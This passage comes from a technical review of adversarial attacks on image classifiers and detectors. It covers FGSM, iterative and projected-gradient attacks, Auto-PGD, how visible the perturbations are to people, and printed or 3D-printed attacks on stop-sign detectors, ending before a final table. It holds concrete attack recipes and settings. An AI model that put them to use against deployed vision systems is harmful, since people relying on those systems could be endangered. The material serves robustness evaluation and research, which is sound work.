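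These participants had advantages over an ordinary viewer. The instructions showed them a clean picture beside one altered at ε = 8, then a different clean picture beside one altered at ε = 1, so they knew what to look for. They also saw five versions of each photograph. The pictures may not have been made with FGSM, since Redgrave and Czajka's other experiments use iterative attacks.

The different tasks probably explain much of the gap between 39% and over 80% at ε = 8. People who know what the noise looks like often find it at ε = 4, while people who see each picture for only a second usually miss it even at ε = 8. In all three studies, most people missed the change at ε = 2 or below, and this finding is more reliable than any single threshold.

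### Does the change have to be invisible?

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers seldom need a change that nobody can see. A spammer needs recipients to be able to read an advertisement, but they have never seen the original, so it doesn't matter whether they could tell the altered version from it. If a filter handles pictures that no person checks, the attacker can use visible noise.

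Redgrave and Czajka take nearly the opposite view. They argue that attacks with a small ε are more dangerous, because a human operator can spot the noise at ε = 8 and work out why the model failed, but has no such clue at ε = 1. Their argument applies to systems where someone looks at the images, as when a radiologist reads scans alongside a classifier, so it doesn't answer the objection for automatic systems.

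A small budget is useful for testing a model, whether or not any attacker would keep to it. If a perturbation is too faint to change what a picture shows, the correct label stays the same, and any new error comes from the model. Researchers can then test thousands of pictures without asking people to relabel them. Eddoubi and colleagues take this view of their stronger perturbations, which they describe as bounded worst cases.

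For such a test, people only have to recognise the picture, even if they can see the noise. They can still recognise MNIST digits at Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbation limit of 64 levels, although the PSNR is only about 12 decibels.

A model that passes a test with a small L∞ budget may still fail against other changes that are equally hard to see. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people judged 11% of image pairs different under an L∞ limit of 4 levels and 12% under an L2 limit of 1,200 levels. A network trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under the first limit but only 3.7% under the second. The test can still expose a weak model, but it doesn't cover every kind of faint change or attackers who don't care whether their changes are seen.

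### Visibility and success together

The table lists the visibility results alongside the damage FGSM does at the same ε. The ImageNet column gives the share of correct answers that the attack turns into errors in Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Inception v3. The last column comes from Shah and colleagues, who attacked a system that marks the joints of every person in a photograph. It gives the share of the system's accuracy score that the attack removes.

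| ε | PSNR of FGSM noise | Ratings of "visible", Shah and colleagues | Pairs called different, Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet answers overturned | Pose score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 dB | 7–14% | – | – | 33% |
| 2 | 42 dB | 8–15% | 7% | 47% | 41% |
| 4 | 36 dB | 22–44% | 11% | 49% | 46% |
| 8 | 30 dB | 48–96% | 39% | 51% | 48% |
| 16 | 24 dB | 77–100% | – | 52% | 51% |
| 32 | 18 dB | 93–100% | – | – | 68% |

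On Inception v3, FGSM has most of its effect at ε = 2, where few people notice the noise. Raising ε to 16 makes the noise visible to most people but changes few more answers. The pose system shows a similar pattern up to ε = 16. The attack does much more damage at ε = 32, but nearly everybody can see the noise. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore loses little effectiveness by keeping ε at 2 or 4.

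Visibility matters more when increasing ε keeps making the attack more successful. Luo and colleagues tested three older ImageNet networks and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. With perturbations that were at most slightly visible, accuracy was still between 10% and 20%, depending on the network. They concluded that some pictures have no invisible perturbation that fools the network, though their two attacks may have failed to find one.

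An attacker who stops at 2 levels to stay hidden also gives up a substantial part of the effect against networks trained to resist attacks. On one such network, Laidlaw and colleagues' L∞ attack raised the error rate from 18.3% on unaltered pictures to 30.4% at ε = 2 and 44.3% at ε = 4.

At ε = 1, FGSM lowered the pose system's score by 33%. When Shah and colleagues replaced the single step with ten smaller ones, the attack lowered the score by 92% at the same ε, so visibility is not what limits FGSM on this system.

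## What does the iterative method change, and why does it succeed more often?

The basic iterative method takes small steps and computes a new gradient before each one, whereas FGSM moves the whole distance ε using a single gradient. Both methods keep the perturbation within the same limit and use only the gradient's signs.

### The procedure

Let X be the original image, X_N the image after N steps, and y the true label. The update that Kurakin and colleagues introduced is

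$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y))\big\}$$

An attacker carries it out as follows.

1. Start at the original image.
2. Run the current image through the network and backpropagate the loss to get the input gradient there.
3. Move every value by the step size α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip the result.
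5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.

Clipping enforces two limits at once. If a value was originally X and the step proposes X′, the clipped value is

$$\min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

With ε = 8, a pixel value that began at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. The method always measures the change from the original image. If it measured from the previous step's image, the allowed range would move with the image and the total change could keep growing.

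Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to be large enough for the image to reach the edge of the budget and small enough to keep the computation manageable.

A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit in ε steps, so the rule leaves a few extra steps. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two of them, because another step has to undo it. A value can therefore take one wrong step at ε = 8, or two at ε = 16, and still reach the limit. Using steps of one whole level also means that an 8-bit file can store every intermediate image exactly.

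### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose an attacker can change two input values by amounts a and b, each by at most ε = 1 in either direction. The classifier is right as long as this function is positive:

$$f(a, b) = 0.5 - a - 0.2b + 2b^2$$

We can treat f as the correct class's lead over its rival, so the loss rises as f falls. At the original image, a and b are zero and f is 0.5.

The slope of f in the a direction is −1 everywhere, so raising a always helps the attacker. The slope in the b direction is −0.2 + 4b, which is slightly negative at the original image but turns positive once b passes 0.05. Beyond that point, raising b helps the classifier.

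Both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both values by 1. The linear approximation predicts that f will fall to −0.7, but f(1, 1) = 1.3, so the correct class has a bigger lead than before. Trying smaller values of ε with the same signs would also fail, because f never drops below 0.32 anywhere along that line.

The iterative method with α = 0.25 takes a different route.

| Step | Position (a, b) | Slope in a | Slope in b | f |
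|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | −1 | 0.8 | 0.325 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | −1 | 0.8 | −0.175 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The first step raises both values, as FGSM did. At the new position the slope in b has changed sign, so the second step lowers b and raises a further. The image reaches the boundary after two steps and is misclassified after three.

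The best value of b is 0.05, but b keeps jumping between 0 and 0.25 because a sign step always has the full length α, however small the slope. A smaller α shortens the jumps. With α = 0.05, b would stop at exactly 0.05, and after 20 steps f would be −0.505, the lowest value within the budget. That is only 0.005 lower than after four steps, and it requires computing five times as many gradients.

The attack ends at (1, 0), on an edge of the allowed square but not at a corner. FGSM always ends at a corner unless a gradient entry is zero or a value reaches the limit of the pixel range. Here f is positive at all four corners (1.3, 1.7, 3.3 and 3.7), so no attack that changes both values by the full budget could succeed.

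A fifth step follows the signs from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.25), and clipping then brings a back to 1 and leaves b at 0.25. At (1, 0.25), f is −0.425, slightly worse for the attacker than after step four. More steps therefore don't guarantee a better result, so a careful attacker keeps the best image found along the way.

### Why shorter steps help

Each step relies on a linear approximation only over the distance α. In the example, the error in the predicted change of f is 2α² per step, so one step of length 1 has an error of 2, while four steps of length 0.25 have an error of 0.125 each, or 0.5 in total. More generally, if the curvature of the loss is bounded, splitting a distance ε into T equal steps divides the bound on the total error by T.

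An iterative attack can still work when the network is quite nonlinear across the whole perturbation budget, as long as it is nearly linear over each step.

Measurements on real networks show that the best direction does change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that iterative perturbations had less in common with the original gradient as ε grew, and some had a negative dot product with it. A linear approximation at the original image predicts that such a perturbation would lower the loss, so FGSM could never produce it.

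### Aiming at the least likely class

The basic method is untargeted. This is good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten clearly different classes, but on ImageNet the method can produce the sled-dog errors mentioned earlier.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore added the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker runs the original image through the network once and notes the class with the lowest probability:

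$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y\; p(y \mid X)$$

For a well-trained classifier, this class usually has nothing to do with the picture. The attacker then keeps it as the target and lowers its loss step by step, with the same α, clipping and number of steps as before:

$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL}))\big\}$$

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the target is fox. The first step raises the fox logit relative to the other two, with a weight of 0.67 on the gap to cat and 0.24 on the gap to dog. If the network is confident in the correct class, nearly all the weight is on the gap to that class, so the method starts by moving the image away from it.

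The target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and a single large step is a poor way to reach it. An iterative attack can adjust its direction as the probabilities of other classes change. It also doesn't have to reach the target to cause an error, since the error rates below count any wrong label.

### The comparison on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues also ran the iterative versions of both attacks on normally trained copies of Inception v3. The table compares the remaining accuracy with their one-step results from earlier.

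| ε | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least-likely class, one step | Least-likely class, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 29.5% | 0.7% |

Iteration improves both attacks at every ε, but by very different amounts. At ε = 16, it lowers accuracy by another 11 points under the untargeted attack and 29 points under the least-likely-class attack. Accuracy under the basic method plateaus as it does under FGSM, but at a lower level.

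A smaller test on 1,000 images gave similar results for three versions of Inception v3, one of which used a different activation function. At ε = 16, the white-box error was 65% to 70% for FGSM, 74% to 79% for the basic method and 99% to 100% for the iterative least-likely-class method. These figures include images that the networks get wrong without any attack.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the basic method with budgets up to ε = 128 and found that it stopped improving at about ε = 48.

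### Why did the basic method stall?

Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the stall, but their top-five results offer a hint. Under the basic method at ε = 16, the network ranked the correct class first for 25.9% of images and in its top five for 28.8%. So the attack usually either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place, with only 2.9% of images in between. In the 1,000-image test of FGSM, one copy of the network ranked the correct class first for 35% of images and in its top five for 54%.

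A gradient of exactly zero on some images would produce this pattern. When the probability of the correct class is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds it to 1, every entry of the gradient becomes zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found many such images on a CIFAR-10 network. FGSM failed on them, and their loss was below 10⁻⁸. Aiming at the second most likely class was generally the best remedy. The least-likely-class method avoids the problem in the same way, because the loss for an improbable target is large.

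However, this is unlikely to have happened on a quarter of ImageNet, because the standard training of Inception v3 includes label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions.

Whatever the cause, the stall isn't a general limit of the method. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked four ImageNet networks at ε = 16 with ten steps, using 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly.

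| Network | FGSM success rate | Iterative FGSM success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

In another test they used α = 1 and let the number of steps grow with ε, much as Kurakin and colleagues had done. The iterative attack's success rate on Inception v3 still soon reached 100% and stayed there, while FGSM's fell when ε was large. Their step size of 1.6 levels therefore doesn't explain the difference from 2016, and the 2016 figures for the basic method seem to understate how well it works against an ordinary network.

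### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues described the attack as a standard optimisation problem, that of finding the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a textbook method for such problems. It takes a step along the gradient and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest point in the allowed region.

Under an L∞ limit the allowed region is a box, so clipping gives the nearest allowed point. Measuring the step by its L∞ norm leads to the sign step, which Mądry and colleagues preferred because it makes α easier to choose. PGD under an L∞ limit is therefore the basic iterative method, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also notes. Under an L2 limit the attacker steps along the rescaled gradient instead, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the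 limit.

In practice, "PGD" usually refers to the iterative method with a random start. The attacker first changes each pixel value by a random amount within the budget, then iterates from there. For a thorough test, the attacker repeats this from several starting points and counts the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

### What a random start adds

The basic method always begins with the gradient at the original image. If that gradient is zero or misleading, every run has the same bad start. A random start gives each run a different first gradient, and different runs can end in different parts of the box.

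Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see where the runs ended. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Yet the final losses for a given image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD finds about the highest loss that any gradient-based attack is likely to find, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

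Repeating the runs can help even if they all end at about the same loss. It did on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

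The two findings are compatible. For an image close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss determines whether the label changes, and the attack needs only one successful run. If each run had an independent 1% chance of fooling the network, 1,000 runs would almost certainly include a success.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a test on this scale for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on 1,000 test images and lowered it to 52.9%. The margin of error for that sample is about 3 points, so the drop is probably real, but the attack required up to 100,000 gradients per image.

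### Step size and number of steps

A pixel value can move at most α times the number of steps. An attack that starts at the original image can use the whole budget only if this distance is at least ε. After a random start, a value may have to move up to 2ε, from one limit to the other. The table compares some published settings.

| Attack | ε | α | Steps | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 levels | 1 level | 20 | 1.25ε |
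| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 levels | 2 levels | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test | 8 levels | 2 levels | 20 | 5ε |

Recent work mostly sets α in proportion to ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) takes ten steps of 2.5ε/10 and calls this a conventional choice that slightly overshoots the limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of 0.25ε and, to measure robustness, runs them from three random starts. Both step sizes are a quarter of ε, as in the worked example.

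An iterative attack can be weaker than FGSM if its steps add up to too little distance. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) encountered this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* with a small neural network that detects intrusions from 43 features of network traffic. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, attacked with budgets from 0 to 0.30 and averaged the network's accuracy over that range, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

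| Attack | α | Furthest travel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD outperforms FGSM only once its steps can together move a feature farther than the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to clipping at small budgets and consider it specific to data scaled in this way. The small step size seems to be a simpler explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so at ε = 0.30 the attack leaves at least two thirds of the budget unused. The same would happen with images. Their remedy, setting the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps, lets the attack use the full budget but leaves no spare steps for a feature that changes direction.

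Small steps help when there are many of them. *ME-Net* (2019) compared three step sizes on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps each, and found that smaller ones, such as 2 levels, made PGD slightly stronger because the search was finer. With 100 steps of 2 levels, any pixel value can cross the whole box many times.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the rule of thumb that the number of steps an attack needs is proportional to ε and inversely proportional to α. According to the guide, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8 with steps of one level should converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Both limits are far above the 10 steps that Kurakin and colleagues used. The guide suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. The seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues would probably fail this check, since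 going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 45.8%.

### Letting the attack set its own step size

A fixed α has to work both for exploring the box and for settling close to a peak. Long steps explore quickly but end in oscillation, as b did in the example, while short steps can settle close to a peak, though it may be a poor one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, for 1,000 steps each on networks trained to resist attacks. The loss usually levelled off at a suboptimal value after a few steps. With very small steps, it took longer to level off but ended no better. An attack can therefore pass the doubling test and still miss adversarial examples.

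Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry any value from one limit to the other. At certain checkpoints the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

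After each halving of the step size α, the search resumes from the best image so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the intervals shrink from 22 steps to 6. If the attack halves α at every checkpoint, α falls from 2ε to ε/128. At ε = 8, that is from 16 pixel levels to 1/16 of a level.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Dong and colleagues had introduced momentum to the iterative method by adding up the gradients from all steps and taking the sign of the total. This made successive moves more alike. The main benefit was that the images fooled other networks more often. The success rate on the attacked network was already near 100% and didn't rise.

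Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was modest, as the table of remaining accuracy shows.

| Loss that the attack maximises | Best fixed-step PGD (momentum, α = ε/4) | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference between the top rival's logit and the correct one | 50.42% | 49.46% |
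| The same difference, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy gains 4 to 5 points, compared with 1 to 2 for adapting the step size, so the choice of loss matters more than the step-size schedule. One reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy is zero when the network is overconfident. Dividing the logits by the gap between two of them removes their overall scale, so very large logits alone can't block the attack.

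Other attacks change the direction or size of the steps. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps Auto-PGD's schedule of step sizes but chooses the direction differently. *WITCHcraft* (2020) draws the step size at random and beats fixed steps on MNIST by a margin that grows with the number of steps. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that the basic method, PGD and the momentum version are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends adding an attack that works on a different principle.

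### Is the extra computation worth it?

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as all of FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues use 20 steps at ε = 16, so their attack takes 20 times as much computation. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that means a million backward passes instead of 50,000. Twenty passes per image is still only a tenth of the 200 estimated earlier for the L-BFGS method.

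The extra computation is worthwhile for an attacker who has the weights of an ordinary network. In tests by Dong and colleagues, using ten gradients instead of one raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100%. The attacker can also stop as soon as the label changes, so many images need fewer than the full number of steps. However, the finer perturbations of iterative attacks are less likely to work after the image is photographed, and they fool other networks less often.

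Extra steps lower accuracy less on networks trained to resist attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. The first six extra steps lowered accuracy by about 1 point each, and the next 13 by about a third of a point each. Croce and Hein later attacked a public version of this network, whose reported accuracy under attack was 47.04%. Auto-PGD with 100 steps and cross-entropy loss lowered it to 44.75%, and the full AutoAttack, which uses many more passes, lowered it to 44.04%.

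Those last few points matter more to somebody measuring robustness than to an attacker, who can move on to an easier image. Every adversarial example that a test misses makes the network look safer than it is. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) applies a similar idea to testing. It gives fewer steps to images that look hard to attack, since some resist even 2,000 steps, and uses the saved steps on images where the attack is more likely to succeed.

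## Do the perturbed images still work after printing, photographing or compressing?

An attacker who can send a file straight to a classifier controls every pixel value. If the classifier gets its images from a camera, the attacker can only put something in front of the lens, such as a printed image, and the printer, lighting and sensor may then change the pixel values by more than the perturbation did. In 2016 nobody knew whether such small perturbations would survive these changes, and Kurakin and colleagues tested this with an office printer and a phone.

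### The photo experiment

They computed the perturbations with full access to Inception v3 and did not adjust them for the camera. Each printed sheet held several pairs of clean and altered pictures, with a QR code in each corner. They photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing the phone roughly straight at the page but not controlling the lighting, angle or distance. Software then found the QR codes, straightened the photo and cut out each picture at its original size. If the software missed a code, they discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

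The tests covered FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method at four values of ε. Each combination of method and ε was tested on two sets of 102 pictures. The first set was drawn at random. The second contained only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with a confidence of at least 80%. The second set represents an attacker who can choose the picture and check the attack on a computer before printing anything.

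To measure how much of an attack the camera undoes, they defined the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation:

$$d = \frac{\text{images right at first, wrong after the attack, right again after the transformation}}{\text{images right at first and wrong after the attack}}$$

Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 pictures right and an attack fools it on 50 of those 80. If the network gets 10 of the 50 right once someone has printed and photographed them, the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%.

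### The strongest attack on screen was the weakest on paper

The table gives the results for random pictures at ε = 16. The last column is an estimate worked out from the rounded percentages.

| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photos | Destruction rate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 6 of 48 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 21 of 52 |
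| Least-likely class, iterative | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 52 of 72 |

Of the three methods, FGSM produced the images that fooled the network most often after being photographed. The least-likely-class method's images fooled it least often, although nearly all of them had worked as digital files. Photographing undid 12.5% of FGSM's successes but also caused new errors, so the network's accuracy on FGSM images hardly changed. Photographing also lowered its accuracy on the clean images in that test, from 85.3% to 79.8%.

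Because the samples are small, the true destruction rate for FGSM, measured at 6 of 48, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%. The range is 28% to 54% for the basic method and 61% to 81% for the least-likely-class method. These ranges don't overlap, so the order of the three attacks is fairly reliable even though the individual percentages are not.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The earlier two-input example shows how this could happen. The iterative attack ended at (1, 0), where f was −0.5 and the label was wrong. If a printer then shifted the second value from 0 to 0.6, f would rise to 0.1 and the label would be right again. The attack had moved the image into a region where the classifier is wrong, between two regions where it is correct, and a disturbance can push the image out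 of that region.

### Confident mistakes did not always last

One would expect the filtered pictures to survive better, since the network misclassified all of them with high confidence. The table lists the destruction rates for both sets.

| ε | FGSM, random | FGSM, filtered | Basic, random | Basic, filtered | Least-likely, random | Least-likely, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
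| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

At every ε, the expectation held for FGSM and failed for both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues infer that iterative attacks often reach high confidence by fitting the perturbation to exact pixel values, and that photographing the image destroys this fit. Some of the differences are within sampling error, but all eight iterative comparisons contradict the expectation.

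For the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, photographing the images seems to have removed the attack's effect completely. In the filtered set, the network correctly classified 93.1% of the altered photos and 92.2% of the clean ones.

When images were printed and photographed, FGSM at ε = 2 lowered accuracy on random pictures by only 11 points compared with clean photos, while ε = 16 lowered it by 43 points. The earlier finding that FGSM loses little effectiveness at ε = 2 therefore doesn't apply to printed images. An attacker whose images must be photographed needs noise that most people can see.

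### Brightness, blur and JPEG

Printing and photographing an image changes it in many ways. To test these changes separately, Kurakin and colleagues used a computer to apply one at a time to 1,000 ImageNet images perturbed at ε = 16.

Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. The destruction rate stayed below 5% for FGSM and the basic method and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. This makes sense because brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, which leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

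Blur, random noise and JPEG compression disrupted the attacks more, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so a change of +16 next to a change of −16 cancels out. JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail to save space. FGSM images again survived best, and no transformation undid every attack.

### The phone app

Kurakin and colleagues also tried printed pictures on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that labels whatever the camera sees. They had computed the perturbations using a different network from the app's, so the attack also had to transfer. The app labelled a clean printout of a washing machine "washer" and mislabelled altered versions of it. They repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016. They gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that such an attack can work but not how often.

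### The objection from distance and angle

A car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, whereas the phone photographed each page from roughly one position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this difference makes physical attacks on cars harmless. They attacked YOLO, which finds and labels objects in a scene, and a traffic-sign classifier. They used a very large ε of 51 to favor the attacks, printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. They then tested whether the detector could find the signs in the photos.

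| Network used to compute the attack | Attack | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Five of the six attacks became weaker with distance, but FGSM computed on the classifier worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarser pattern, which a distant camera can still resolve. However, the 22% figure probably means 2 signs out of 9, since the detector found only 30% of the 30 clean printouts at that distance.

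They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. A car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. There was much less evidence on viewing angle, all of it from one poster about 20 cm from the camera, which the detector labelled a toilet from one angle.

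These tests show that existing attacks failed, but they don't rule out a successful one. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector was partly wasted on outputs unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether anyone could make an example that works from most viewpoints.

### Optimising over many views

In the OpenAI post *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) acknowledged that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. But he also produced a version that kept its wrong label under random changes of scale, rotation and position.

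Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and looks for one image x′ that works well on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log p(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

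The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

At each step the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 under three transformations. The average is positive, so the attacker raises the value, although this weakens the attack slightly under the second transformation. If a pattern is so fine that its effect reverses whenever the image shifts by a pixel, its effects nearly cancel in the average. The method therefore favours changes that help under most transformations.

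Athalye and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target classes. Inception v3 chose the target class under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle patterned to be classified as a rifle and a baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photos of each from various viewpoints.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
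|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

This settles the question of angle, at least for a classifier, but not fully the question of distance, because the simulated camera distance used to design the objects ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while a car approaches a sign from much further away. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

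### Stop signs that fool detectors

In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that two standard detectors still recognised altered signs that another group had used to fool a classifier. That group had cropped each photo to the sign before classifying it, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself.

By December, three of the sceptics had fooled a detector themselves, as they reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Like the basic iterative method, their attack used sign steps of one pixel level, but it averaged the gradient over frames from many videos and took hundreds or thousands of steps. The network Faster R-CNN detected a sign printed with their most extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. A less extreme pattern had no clear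 effect.

They also halved the resolution of the digital images and enlarged them again. The detector then found all ten signs with faint changes made for a single image, but only 8 of the 110 signs with a strong pattern made for many views.

Faint perturbations made for one view usually fail from another, and attacks that work from many views need changes that people can see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on stop-sign detectors, describes its perturbations as overt. Most later physical attacks have used visible stickers and patches, which are not small perturbations in the FGSM sense.

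### Faint perturbations with the camera in the loop

Faint perturbations can still work after being printed and photographed if the viewpoint is nearly fixed and the attacker can test with the real equipment. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2016 experiment with a newer network, ResNet-50, and six pictures. The attacker prints and photographs the current image, computes the loss on the photo, and backpropagates as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. The resulting gradient is approximate, but FGSM and PGD use only its signs. If brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photo, the sign is usually right.

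The table gives the number of photographed pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. It got five of the six right without an attack.

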